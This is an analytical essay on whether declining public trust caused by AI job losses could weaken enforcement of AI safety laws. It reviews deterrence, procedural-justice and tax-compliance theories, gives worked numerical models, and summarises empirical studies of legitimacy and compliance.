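# Declining trust in institutions and the enforcement of AI safety rules

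## The argument, the terms and the rules concerned

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and company commitments meant to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that act against their operators' intentions. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and the largest AI companies have written their own policies. These rules work only if the companies and individuals they cover obey them or governments can make them do so. AI is also changing the labour market, and some researchers fear that job losses will turn people against the institutions that write and enforce the rules.

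That fear rests on a chain of four claims:

1. AI disrupts work and incomes.
2. People blame institutions such as governments, courts and regulators, and trust them less.
3. Lower trust reduces compliance with rules, or reduces political support for them.
4. AI safety rules then go unenforced.

The argument fails if any of its four claims is false. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent.

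Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the economist David Autor's optimistic view that AI will create more than enough jobs to replace those it destroys, and will let less experienced workers in fields such as law perform as well as skilled colleagues. The article argues that empirical research has undermined this view. But the argument about trust may hold even without mass unemployment. Heavy job losses in a few occupations or regions, or a widespread expectation of losses, could be enough to make many people lose trust in their government.

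Whether people then blame institutions depends partly on what the institutions do. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, looked at Britain after the Brexit vote and the United States under Donald Trump, and traced the sense that government was failing people to the combination of disruption from technological change and policymakers' indifference to it. On that account, a government that responds well might keep the public's trust through a bad shock. Slow and clumsy help could itself reduce trust. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that existing social insurance does this through complicated eligibility checks and late payments. People can also blame something other than institutions. Levi notes that Trump found a receptive audience when he told struggling workers that their jobs had gone overseas or to immigrants, without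 mentioning technology. A worker who accepts that explanation may want tariffs or border controls and have no opinion about AI regulators.

Arguments that start from rapid job loss reach opposite predictions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down arguments about AI risk into their steps, found five speakers who reasoned that AI would hit jobs faster than institutions could adapt. One went further and argued that people shut out of the economy lose their stake in the system, which pushes society towards revolution or authoritarian control. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, instead expect rapid job loss to mobilise labour movements and build enough pressure for an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. They think gradual automation would create less pressure, because scattered workers would blame themselves for failing to retrain. They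 also concede that sudden unemployment could bring an authoritarian backlash and make the cooperation needed for a ban harder to achieve. A fast shock might therefore weaken AI rules or produce much stricter ones, and we cannot predict which from the size of the shock alone.

### Legitimacy as a belief

Legitimacy, as the German sociologist Max Weber defined it, is the belief among those subject to an authority that it has the right to make and enforce rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that faith in a social order made people's behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit could.

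The British political theorist David Beetham thought this definition had been a disaster for social science. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he argued that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their beliefs, which is different from their believing it to be legitimate. His test has three parts: those in power must have acquired it and must use it according to established rules; beliefs that rulers and ruled share must justify those rules; and the ruled must show their consent through some public act, such as voting or swearing an oath. His example is the British electoral system, which by the time he wrote had produced results further and further from the parties' shares of the vote. People's beliefs about representation hadn't changed, but the system matched them less well, and its legitimacy had weakened before the public took much notice.

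The belief definition is still used despite Beetham's objection, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) even cites Beetham in support of it. The definition is practical because researchers can ask people what they believe and then check whether they obey. But Beetham's objection still matters when interpreting surveys. A government could promise support to displaced workers and fail to deliver it for years, with little change in the polls until a dispute exposed the failure.

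Whether an authority deserves obedience is a separate question, which belongs to moral philosophy. John Rawls framed it as whether a state could justify its use of coercion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people who follow its directives do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgement. A competent AI regulator could pass Raz's test easily, since few people can judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, and the public might still regard it as a tool of the industry. Conversely, governments have often won popular support for morally dubious laws, as Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) point out in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*. Only the public's belief that an authority deserves obedience matters to the four-part argument, because that belief might change how people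 behave.

A government that loses legitimacy can still enforce its rules, but Levi and colleagues expect it to spend more on monitoring and punishment to get the same obedience. Beetham agrees that coercion must grow and that it is expensive, and adds that people who obey only under threat cooperate badly. A teacher whose pupils see no value in education, for example, spends the lesson keeping order. The last step of the argument therefore depends on whether regulators have the staff, money and legal powers to make up for lost goodwill, and on how much they needed that goodwill. An agency that relies on companies to report their own accidents needs a lot of it.

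### Trust, support and obedience

Writers on this subject often treat three attitudes as one. Institutional trust is the expectation that a government, regulator or court will act competently and in the public interest. Support for a rule means wanting that particular rule to exist. Willingness to obey means being ready to do what the rule requires, and compliance is doing it for any reason, including fear of a fine. Many drivers support speed limits but break them, and a company can lobby hard against a safety law and then comply with it fully.

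Levi and colleagues keep most of these apart in their model. People judge a government's leaders, its administrative competence and its performance, and those judgements determine how far they trust it. Trust, together with a separate judgement about whether officials follow fair procedures, produces a sense of obligation to obey, which then leads to compliance. They tested part of this model on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They measured whether people felt they should defer to the police, the courts and the tax department, but not whether they actually did so.

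Trust and support can even move in opposite directions. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In it, 82 per cent wanted AI or robots to be carefully managed, but only 26 per cent had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest. The paper also reviews earlier research on regulation in general. In one study, people who distrusted others were more likely to want government regulation, even where they thought the government was corrupt. A later study suggested that people favour regulation when they trust the government more than major companies.

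If that comparison is what counts, it matters a great deal whom AI makes people angry with. Abiri applies the idea of legitimacy to AI systems and the companies behind them, and warns that systems whose power people do not accept as rightful invite resistance and a regulatory backlash. Such anger would tend to produce more rules. The fear about enforcement concerns anger at the public bodies that would have to apply those rules. In the 2018 survey the companies were ahead, with 41 per cent confident in "tech companies" to manage AI, although individual firms did worse than the category and Facebook did worst.

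### The rules and who must follow them

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers and imposes heavier duties on the higher tiers. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they must also report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and developers will send their incident reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Voluntary commitments are promises companies make about their own conduct, for example to test a model before releasing it.

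These rules apply to very different groups. One group is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and applies some duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So few companies meet both conditions that a regulator could know each of them by name.

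Businesses that use AI, such as employers who screen applicants with it or banks that assess loans, are far more numerous, and regulators are mostly unaware of them until someone complains. Websites that host models for download also matter because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or alter. Finally, individuals may use a company's AI service or run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no company can watch what they do with it.

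### Three routes from distrust to weak enforcement

SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, does not bind most of the people who lose work to AI. Distrust among these workers could therefore weaken the enforcement of AI safety rules only through its effect on other people, and this could happen in three ways.

Direct disobedience is the most familiar way that declining trust could weaken enforcement. People who no longer accept a regulator's right to give orders stop following them wherever they can get away with it. This is easiest to imagine among individuals and small businesses, because they are numerous and hard to monitor. Sterri and Skjelbred raise a more serious possibility, in which rising unemployment among highly educated people increases the number who are both able and willing to use AI to do serious harm. Frontier developers seem less likely to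 disobey for these reasons, since their executives have not lost their jobs to AI and have fines, customers and investors to think about. They could still come to resent a regulator they found unfair or incompetent, but that could happen even in a country where the public trusted its government completely.

A loss of public pressure would affect frontier developers more. Companies often behave well because customers, journalists, employees and voters would otherwise make trouble for them, and disclosure laws depend heavily on this pressure. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency to secure safety and accountability. A published framework does little if nobody reads it, or if its readers assume that complaining is useless. Distrust could lead to such resignation, though it could also make people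 read more suspiciously.

Job losses might weaken public pressure even if people trust institutions as much as before. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken the means people use to control large institutions, such as voting and consumer choice. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) builds on that argument to claim that AI safety cannot be separated from what happens in the labour market. People lose leverage because workers whom no employer needs cannot threaten to strike, and people with little money cannot do much by boycotting a product.

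The remaining route is through politicians, who can cut a regulator's budget, delay a law or repeal it. This can work even if companies obey every law, because they have fewer laws to follow. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the US House proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Politicians have many motives for such a bill, including industry lobbying and a dislike of fifty different sets of rules, so the draft is not evidence that public distrust played a part.

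Politicians do not always move in one direction either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Voters angry about lost jobs might back the new federal power because they want someone to restrain the companies, or might equally oppose it because they no longer believe Washington would use it on their behalf.

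## Why people and firms obey rules: theories and models

Whether distrust leads people to break rules depends on why they were obeying them. A taxpayer who pays only to avoid a fine will keep paying as long as a fine is likely, whatever they think of the government, but one who pays out of duty may stop if they decide the government no longer deserves their taxes. Most people probably have both reasons, and the main theories of compliance differ on how these reasons interact.

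### Fear of penalties

Economists usually start from deterrence, which is compliance produced by the expected penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Suppose an offence brings a gain of Y, and the offender faces a probability p of conviction and a penalty f. The offender's expected utility is then

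pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given amount of money. For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, the only thing that matters about enforcement is the expected penalty, p times f. A fine of 30 with a one-in-two chance of conviction deters that person exactly as much as a fine of 150 with a one-in-ten chance.

In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on penalties and on a variable u, which covers everything else that affects the decision, including a person's willingness to break the law and the income they can earn legally. Felt duty, the part of a person's reason to comply that does not come from fear of penalties, is part of u, but the model doesn't explain what creates it or might destroy it. A worker who loses a job to AI has less to gain from staying within the law, so the model predicts more offences after mass job losses even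 if trust in government doesn't change. A rise in crime after layoffs would therefore not, by itself, be evidence of lost legitimacy.

The model also suggests a cheap solution for a regulator with few staff. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (Feldman, 2025) also reviews research in which people seem to care more about the likelihood of detection than about the severity of the punishment. In work by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues, for example, frequent inspections with small fines were more effective than an economically equivalent policy.

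The likelihood of a penalty is several likelihoods multiplied together. In *Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen offer regulators a checklist of 14 questions, adapted from one developed with the Dutch Ministry of Justice. It has separate questions on the risk of inspection, the risk that an inspection will find the violation, and the risk that the regulator will then punish it. If each had a one-in-two chance, only one violation in eight would lead to a penalty. An AI regulator might be almost certain to read a company's published safety framework but unlikely to discover that its engineers had skipped a test.

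In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) accept that deterrence can work but think authorities rarely have the resources to keep the risk of punishment high for long. They consider it most practical when officials monitor a small group of known people, such as offenders on probation who have to take drug tests. Frontier AI developers are also a small group whose members are known.

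### Fair treatment

The psychologist Tom Tyler's own theory is that people feel obliged to obey an authority they see as legitimate, and that they judge its legitimacy mostly by procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how it decides and treats people. Tyler and colleagues divide fair procedure into four elements:

- Voice: people can tell their side of the story before officials decide.
- Neutrality: officials apply consistent rules to the facts, and explain how they do it.
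- Respect: officials treat people with courtesy and observe their rights.
- Trustworthy motives: people believe that officials sincerely want to do what is best for them.

Principles of fair treatment apply when officials write rules as well as when they enforce them. A company might resent AI rules that a regulator wrote without consulting anyone, even if inspectors later treated the company politely and consistently. Politeness also cannot make up for a pattern of unfair treatment. Young people whom the police have stopped repeatedly tend to regard later stops as unfair, however the officers behave.

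The theory treats fairness as separate from results. When Tyler and colleagues wrote, violent crime in the United States had fallen by 48 per cent since 1993, but the share of Americans with high confidence in the police had barely changed, from 52 per cent in 1993 to 53 per cent in 2014. If the same holds for economic policy, people who lost their jobs to AI could still accept the government's authority, provided officials listened to them and applied the rules evenly. A government that kept unemployment low could also lose people's respect if it ignored their complaints.

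Legitimacy is most useful for rules that people don't already believe in. Most people think murder is wrong and would avoid it even if it were legal, but many see nothing immoral in downloading music illegally. A duty to file an incident report with a state agency is more like the rule about music, since few people would feel bound by it unless they respected the agency or the law. Tyler and colleagues also expect legitimacy to matter more for active cooperation, such as giving evidence to the police, than for obedience. The equivalent in AI is an engineer telling a regulator about an accident the company has concealed.

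### Bargains and free-riders

In Levi's theory, compliance also depends on what other people do. She calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when people choose to comply but know that the state can punish those who refuse. She expects this from people who see that the government keeps its promises, follows fair processes, and is able and willing to punish free-riders, who benefit from a rule without obeying it.

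Levi and colleagues argue that punishment encourages compliance less by making people afraid of being caught, as deterrence theory holds, than by assuring them that the authorities will catch others who cheat. In Australia in the 1970s, workers whose employers deducted tax from their pay protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. These workers had little opportunity to evade tax themselves, and they objected to paying while richer people did not.

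The same reasoning applies to AI developers, because a company that delays a product to finish its safety tests can lose customers to a rival that skips them. The company might keep testing as long as its rivals do, but stop once one of them gets away with cheating. This could happen even if public trust in government didn't change.

How much enforcement people need to see depends on what they think of the government. Levi argues that people who find it neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only when coerced. Those who find it trustworthy comply if they believe the government will make free-riders comply too, and those who also find it legitimate comply even without that belief.

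In this theory, job losses can look like a broken bargain. Levi uses the term "moral economy" for the obligations that citizens, governments and companies owe one another outside the market. By the middle of the twentieth century, most industrial countries had established labour rights and benefits that shared the gains from rising productivity more evenly. If AI made companies much more productive while workers lost income and the government did nothing, many people could reasonably conclude that the government had not met its obligations. But their reaction would depend on what they had expected. Levi cites research in which rural populations with poor services often trusted their government more than people with fairly good services did, because they expected less of it. A government that promised to retrain every displaced worker and then failed might lose more trust than one that had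 promised little.

### Power and trust together

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) combines fear of punishment and a sense of duty in its "slippery slope" framework. Power is taxpayers' perception of how well the tax authority can detect and punish evasion. Trust is the general opinion that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. Where both are low, people evade tax whenever it pays. More power produces enforced compliance and more trust produces voluntary compliance, with diminishing returns in each case.

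In this framework, an authority's power and people's trust in it can substitute for each other. Changes in either matter most when the other is low, and changes in trust wouldn't matter at all if the authority were powerful enough to force everyone to pay their taxes. Researchers developed the framework to make sense of inconsistent findings about fines and audits, and it has since been tested in 44 countries.

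The framework is named for compliance's tendency to slide downwards, because power and trust also affect each other. People who trust tax officials help them, for instance by reporting corporate tax evasion, so an authority that loses trust also loses information it needs to catch evaders. More power can raise trust if honest taxpayers see officials catching cheats, or reduce it if they take frequent audits as a sign that officials distrust everyone. Kirchler and colleagues describe how this could become a spiral in which a taxpayer who has lost trust sees a routine audit as an accusation and feels entitled to hide income. The authority responds with a more thorough audit, which the taxpayer takes as proof of unfair treatment. Responsive regulation, in which officials begin with persuasion and turn to penalties if it fails, is partly an attempt to avoid such spirals. An upward spiral is also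 possible, but it is harder to start because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

### What the theories predict when trust falls

The theories can be hard to tell apart while trust and enforcement are both strong, since they all predict that most people will comply. Their predictions differ when either trust or enforcement weakens.

| Theory | If trust falls and penalties stay the same | If penalties become less likely and trust stays the same |
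|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (Becker) | Compliance holds unless people also become more willing to break the law | Compliance falls |
| Procedural justice (Tyler and colleagues) | Compliance falls if people think officials have acted unfairly | Compliance falls less, because many people obey out of duty |
| Quasi-voluntary compliance (Levi) | Compliance falls, and falls further as people see others cheating | Compliance falls even among willing people, because cheats go unpunished |
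| Slippery slope (Kirchler and colleagues) | Compliance falls most where the authority is weak | Compliance falls most where trust is already low |

The theories also imply different remedies. On the deterrence view, a government facing widespread distrust should hire more inspectors. Under Tyler's theory, it should consult people and explain its decisions. More inspections might make matters worse if companies took them as an insult, a risk identified in the slippery slope framework. Levi's theory gives a reason to prosecute one prominent offender even when the other companies don't intend to break the rule, because they need to see that they are not the only ones complying.

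### A regulator with ten cases a year

A simple example with invented numbers shows how distrust and weak enforcement can combine. Suppose that companies are indifferent to risk, that obeying a rule costs each of them 10, and that the fine for breaking it is 30. The regulator can bring 10 cases a year, chooses them at random from the violators, and wins them all.

If 20 companies are breaking the rule, each has a one-in-two chance of a fine. The expected penalty is 15, which is more than the cost of complying, so breaking the rule doesn't pay. If 50 companies are breaking it, the chance drops to one in five and the expected penalty to 6, so the threat of a fine is no longer enough to deter them by itself. This drop follows from Becker's accounting, in which convictions equal the probability of conviction times the number of offences. If the regulator cannot increase convictions, the probability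 must fall as offences rise.

Now suppose managers feel some duty to obey the law and would give up 5 rather than break it. With 50 violators, the expected penalty of 6 and the duty of 5 add up to 11, so a company still has enough reason to comply. If the duty falls to 2, the total is only 8 and the company breaks the rule. To restore compliance, the regulator must raise the expected penalty to at least 8. This means catching 8/30 of the 50 violators, or just over 13, so it must bring 14 cases instead of 10.

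The same arithmetic gives a tipping point. With ten cases a year, the expected penalty is 300 divided by the number of violators. A company with a duty of 5 complies until there are 60 violators, but one with a duty of 2 complies only up to 37. As duty falls, more companies break the rule, and it takes fewer violators to make the others stop complying, because each new violator lowers the expected penalty for the rest.

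The effect of falling duty depends on the starting point. With 20 violators, a fall in duty from 5 to 2 makes no difference, because the expected penalty of 15 is enough by itself. A regulator might therefore see no effect from growing distrust for years and then lose control quickly. It could also respond by raising the fine. With 50 violators and a duty of 2, a fine just above 40 would have the same effect as the four extra cases.

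If a rule covers only five companies, the regulator can bring a case against every one that breaks it, and each faces the full fine of 30 regardless of how its managers feel. Frontier developers are in roughly this position when anyone can see a violation, such as failing to publish a required safety framework. When a company can hide a violation, the regulator must first find it, and may need help from employees who trust the regulator enough to come forward.

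### A model of trust and controversy

The ten-case example treats duty as a number set from outside the model. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) instead models how the public's trust in AI systems that governments use to make decisions, for example about welfare payments, changes over time. This differs from trust in the agencies that regulate AI, but the same mechanism might apply.

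The model follows a group of people who influence one another's trust and react to controversies. Trust changes from one period to the next according to

Tₜ₊₁ = AWTₜ + (I − A)T₁ + BSₜ

Here T is a list of each person's trust and S a list of how much controversy each perceives. W records who influences whom, and A how open each person is to influence. T₁ is the trust each person started with, towards which they tend to return (I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1). B is how strongly each person reacts to controversy, and it is negative because controversy reduces trust. Controversy follows

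Sₜ₊₁ = μ + the sum, over every period i from 0 to t, of γᵗ⁻ⁱ(αTᵢ + βSᵢ)

where μ is a background level of controversy and β is self-excitation, the extent to which one controversy leads to another. The memory factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so old events count for less than recent ones. The remaining term, α, is the effect of trust on controversy.

Lai and colleagues work out whether trust recovers from a shock by combining the equations into a single matrix that turns a disturbance in one period into the disturbance in the next. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies particular patterns of disturbance. Every disturbance eventually dies away if the largest absolute value among them is below 1, and almost any disturbance grows if it is above 1.

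With only one person the matrices become ordinary numbers, and the eigenvalues λ are the solutions of

(a − λ)(γ + β − λ) = αb

where a is the persistence of trust from one period to the next and b is the person's reaction to controversy. Take a persistence of 0.6 and a coupling product αb of −0.05. If memory plus self-excitation, γ + β, comes to 0.7, the equation becomes λ² − 1.3λ + 0.47 = 0. Its solutions are complex numbers with a modulus of √0.47, or about 0.69. Trust swings around its usual level while the disturbance shrinks by roughly 31 per cent a period, and only about a tenth of it remains after six. If γ + β is 1.2, the solutions are 0.7 and 1.1. The disturbance now comes to grow by 10 per cent a period, which doubles it in a little over seven.

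In this model, high trust can be fragile because people's starting trust, T₁, affects the level at which trust settles but isn't in the matrix that determines recovery. A country could have great confidence in its government's AI systems and still be unable to recover from a scandal, if people remember controversies for a long time and each one sets off others. A sceptical country where controversies fade quickly could be stable. In simulations of ten people, splitting them into two groups that rarely listened to each other gave the groups different levels of trust but hardly changed the point at which the system became unstable.

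A shock cannot move the system across that point either, because it changes trust but not the matrix. If the model applied to job losses, a single wave of layoffs would do lasting damage only where trust already could not recover, or where the layoffs also changed how people remember and spread grievances.

Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust increases controversy, because people pay more attention to the failures of a system they relied on and react more strongly against them. They present this as a modelling choice, but it fits the fear about AI and jobs badly, since the argument about job losses usually supposes that distrust increases controversy. Reversing only the sign of α, the effect of trust on controversy, makes the coupling product +0.05 and raises the figure of 0.69 in the one-person example to about 0.88. Trust would still recover, but a disturbance would take about 18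 periods instead of six to shrink to a tenth of its original size.

Lai and colleagues have not calibrated any of these numbers against data, so the model cannot show whether a real country is near the boundary. The model is also linear, so trust in an unstable system keeps moving away from its starting level without limit, whereas real trust cannot fall below zero. A recovery in trust is not always a good sign, since trust may return because people gave up complaining about a system that had treated them unfairly.

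### What theory alone cannot show

The theories are difficult to test against one another because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A company that files its safety report on time may fear a fine, respect the regulator or simply have a good compliance department. Levi similarly notes that disobedience can be a protest but can also come from greed, laziness or ignorance of the rule. Feldman doubts that researchers can isolate a single motive, since people often comply for several reasons at once. Disciplines also define motives differently. Legal scholars usually count respect for a legitimate authority as an intrinsic motive, whereas psychologists often reserve "intrinsic" for doing something for its own sake. There is also no established numerical value for the strength of a manager's sense of duty.

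It's also uncertain how much governments' actions affect people's sense of duty to obey the law. Feldman and co-authors surveyed 716 law students in the Netherlands, the United States, Israel and China, and found no significant differences between the countries in how obliged the students felt to obey the law. If this sense of duty depended closely on a country's institutions, we would expect students living under such different political systems to answer differently. But law students are an unusual group, and the questions may have been too crude to detect differences that exist.

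The theories also don't explain how far anger at one institution spreads to others. Parker and Nielsen ask separately whether people respect the regulator, accept the particular rule and believe in obeying the law generally. A software engineer who blames the national government for unemployment might still think that testing AI models for dangerous abilities is sensible, and cooperate with the agency that requires it.

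This theory is also harder to apply to companies, because much of it grew out of research on taxpayers and people dealing with the police. A company's decision may pass through managers, lawyers and investors who have different reasons to comply. Parker and Nielsen add that a firm with more money and expertise is better able to follow the rules, but also to evade them or fight the regulator.

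## Do people comply more with authorities they see as legitimate?

People who see an authority as legitimate are somewhat more likely to obey it, but researchers have found it hard to show that seeing it as legitimate causes them to obey. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about the police, the courts and tax offices. A typical survey asks people whether they trust the police and feel obliged to obey them, then asks the same people which laws they have broken. Studies that use experiments or tax records provide better evidence about causes, but there are far fewer of them.

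### Surveys of attitudes and offending

Walters and Bolger (2019), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 196 correlations between procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance. These came from 64 studies that appeared between 1990 and early 2018, covering 95 samples and more than 112,000 people. (A correlation of 0 means two things show no consistent relationship, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.) Procedural justice and legitimacy had a fairly strong correlation of 0.47. Compliance had a correlation of only 0.14 with legitimacy and 0.10 with procedural justice.

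Suppose that half of a population sees the police as legitimate and half obeys a particular law. If the correlation between the two were 0.14, 57 per cent of the people who see the police as legitimate would obey the law, compared with 43 per cent of everyone else.

Even this difference may not be an effect of legitimacy. People who have been arrested several times may resent the police for it, and strict parents may raise children who both respect the police and stay out of trouble. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can at least measure attitudes before behaviour. In one, researchers asked 359 Australian tax offenders how legitimate they found the tax authority and measured their compliance four years later. The correlation was 0.22. Across all the longitudinal samples it was 0.23, or 0.19 after Walters and Bolger adjusted for weaker results that may have gone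 unpublished.

Walters and Bolger also ran a path analysis, which estimates each link in Tyler's theory while holding the remaining variable constant. Each figure below is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in another.

| Samples | Procedural justice to legitimacy | Legitimacy to compliance | Procedural justice directly to compliance |
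|---|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 0.455 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
| 12 longitudinal | 0.323 | 0.215 | −0.007 |

In the longitudinal samples, fair treatment no longer predicted compliance directly, but legitimacy still did. If these figures reflect causes, fair treatment improves compliance only by making an authority seem more legitimate. The combined effect is small, at about 0.07 standard deviations (0.323 × 0.215).

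Walters and Bolger mention that legitimacy can also come from how well the police and courts perform, and from whether people think outcomes are fairly shared out. A government that consulted everyone politely about AI could therefore still lose legitimacy if most of the gains went to a few companies.

The evidence for the longitudinal result is thin, because only five of the 12 samples had data on all three variables. The time between measurements also varied across studies. The Australian tax study measured compliance six years after fairness, which made fairness less likely to predict compliance. Walters and Bolger were surprised that legitimacy predicted compliance better over several years than at a single moment, since correlations usually weaken with time, and they want others to replicate the finding.

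The results also varied by country. In 27 national samples from the European Social Survey, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance ranged from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. The survey measured compliance by asking people whether they had made false insurance claims or bought stolen goods in the previous five years, and some offenders presumably lied.

Walters and Bolger found no significant difference between studies of behaviour and studies of intentions. But most of the behaviour was self-reported, and some of the intentions were closer to opinions. Researchers in Poland, for example, measured students' compliance by asking how wrong it was to break the law. Many legitimacy scales ask whether people ought to obey, so answers about legitimacy would probably correlate with answers like these even if neither affected what people did. One of the few studies with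 an official measure of behaviour followed 1,169 Dutch prisoners for 18 months after their release. The correlation between legitimacy and avoiding a new conviction was 0.11.

### An experiment in 44 countries

An experiment can rule out the influence of upbringing and past arrests by randomly choosing who deals with a trustworthy authority. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*. They asked 14,509 students to imagine running their own business and having to pay tax in an invented country called Varosia.

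Each student read one of four descriptions of Varosia, which varied the two factors in the slippery slope framework: trust in the authorities and the authorities' power. In the high-trust versions, citizens trusted the authorities, which were transparent, gave free tax advice and cared what people thought. In the low-trust versions, the authorities had none of these qualities. Powerful authorities had a large budget, prosecuted tax crimes effectively and imposed heavy fines, while weak ones had little money, rarely succeeded in prosecuting anyone and imposed small fines.

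The students then rated, on a nine-point scale, how likely they would be to pay their taxes honestly. The statistical model gives these estimates for a male student of average age:

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted authorities | 4.86 | 6.50 |
| Trusted authorities | 6.29 | 7.56 |

Trust raised intended compliance by 1.43 points when enforcement was weak and by 1.06 when it was strong. Strong enforcement raised it by 1.64 points when trust was low and by 1.28 when trust was high. Together, trust and strong enforcement raised compliance by 0.37 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Batrancea and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting enforcement to work better under a trusted authority.

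Trust and power could therefore partly substitute for each other. Strong enforcement offset about a quarter of the drop in compliance that a loss of trust would otherwise have caused. The interaction between trust and power was negative, indicating substitution, in only 13 countries. It was not significant in 30 and was positive in Pakistan. Trust increased intended compliance in all 44 countries, and power did so everywhere except Pakistan.

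Strong enforcement also changed the students' reasons for paying. It reduced their willingness to pay for the sake of the state and other citizens by 0.26 points under distrusted authorities, but increased it by 0.22 under trusted ones. This fits the warning that people may take frequent audits from a distrusted authority as an insult. Yet overall intended compliance under distrusted authorities still rose by 1.64 points. A distrusted regulator that hired more inspectors might therefore increase compliance even if people resented it.

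The effects shrank when the questions became more specific. Batrancea and colleagues described five opportunities to cheat, such as leaving a customer's cash payment off a tax return, and asked the students how likely they would be to take them. Trust reduced intended evasion by 0.56 points, and power reduced it by 0.27. In these answers, trust and power slightly reinforced each other, so the finding that they substitute for each other may depend on how researchers ask about honesty.

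Even the specific questions were about imaginary money. Most of the students were studying economics or business, their average age was 21, and few are likely to have run a company. The descriptions also changed several things at once. Students in the high-trust group learned that other citizens trusted the authorities, and may have concluded that those citizens paid their taxes. Part of the apparent effect of trust could then come from the reassurance about free-riders that Levi describes.

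### Tax returns after a change of president

Cullen, Turner and Washington (2021), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion*, used changes in the president's party to test whether attitudes towards government affect tax evasion in the United States. When the presidency passes from one party to the other, a strongly Republican or Democratic county moves into or out of alignment with the president's party, but its residents still pay federal income tax to the same agency. This makes it possible to study real taxpayers in something close to an experiment.

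Cullen and colleagues found that when a county was aligned with the president, its taxpayers reported more easily hidden income. They also made fewer suspect claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Fewer of their returns triggered an audit, and fewer audits found that they owed more tax. Alignment also gave people more favourable views of taxation and government spending.

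This study didn't ask people about their own honesty, so it is stronger evidence about behaviour than the surveys or the Varosia experiment. A rise in reported income alone would be ambiguous, because people pleased with an election may also work more or expand their businesses. Extra work or business growth would not so easily explain the fall in suspect claims and in audits that found unpaid tax.

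The study is also relevant to whether anger at one institution spreads to others, which the theories leave open. A new president doesn't change how politely local tax officials treat people. If people cheat more because they dislike the president, the tax agency can lose compliance through no fault of its own. An AI regulator might also lose compliance because people are angry at a government that failed to help displaced workers.

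That comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, taxes pay for the president's programmes, so opposing those programmes gives people a motive to withhold tax but not to ignore a safety rule. Second, when compliance falls in Republican counties under a Democratic president, it may rise in Democratic ones, whereas widespread job losses could reduce trust in both at once, and there might be no offsetting gain elsewhere.

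### Whether fair treatment changes behaviour

American police reformers adopted Tyler's idea that fair treatment builds legitimacy, and a presidential task force repeated it in 2015. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017) that nobody had established that a policy of fairer policing would change people's beliefs and thereby make them more law-abiding. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated by the police tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law.

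In a reply in the same volume, Tyler agreed that there was little research of this kind on the police, but argued that large bodies of work in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep welcomed that agreement but still disagreed with him about what to tell policymakers, who they thought needed to hear plainly that the evidence was weak.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer studies and still found no proof of a causal link to compliance. They argue mainly that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of experience, including their family, their community and its history, so a few respectful encounters are unlikely to change those views much. They say their objection is not only to the lack of randomised trials.

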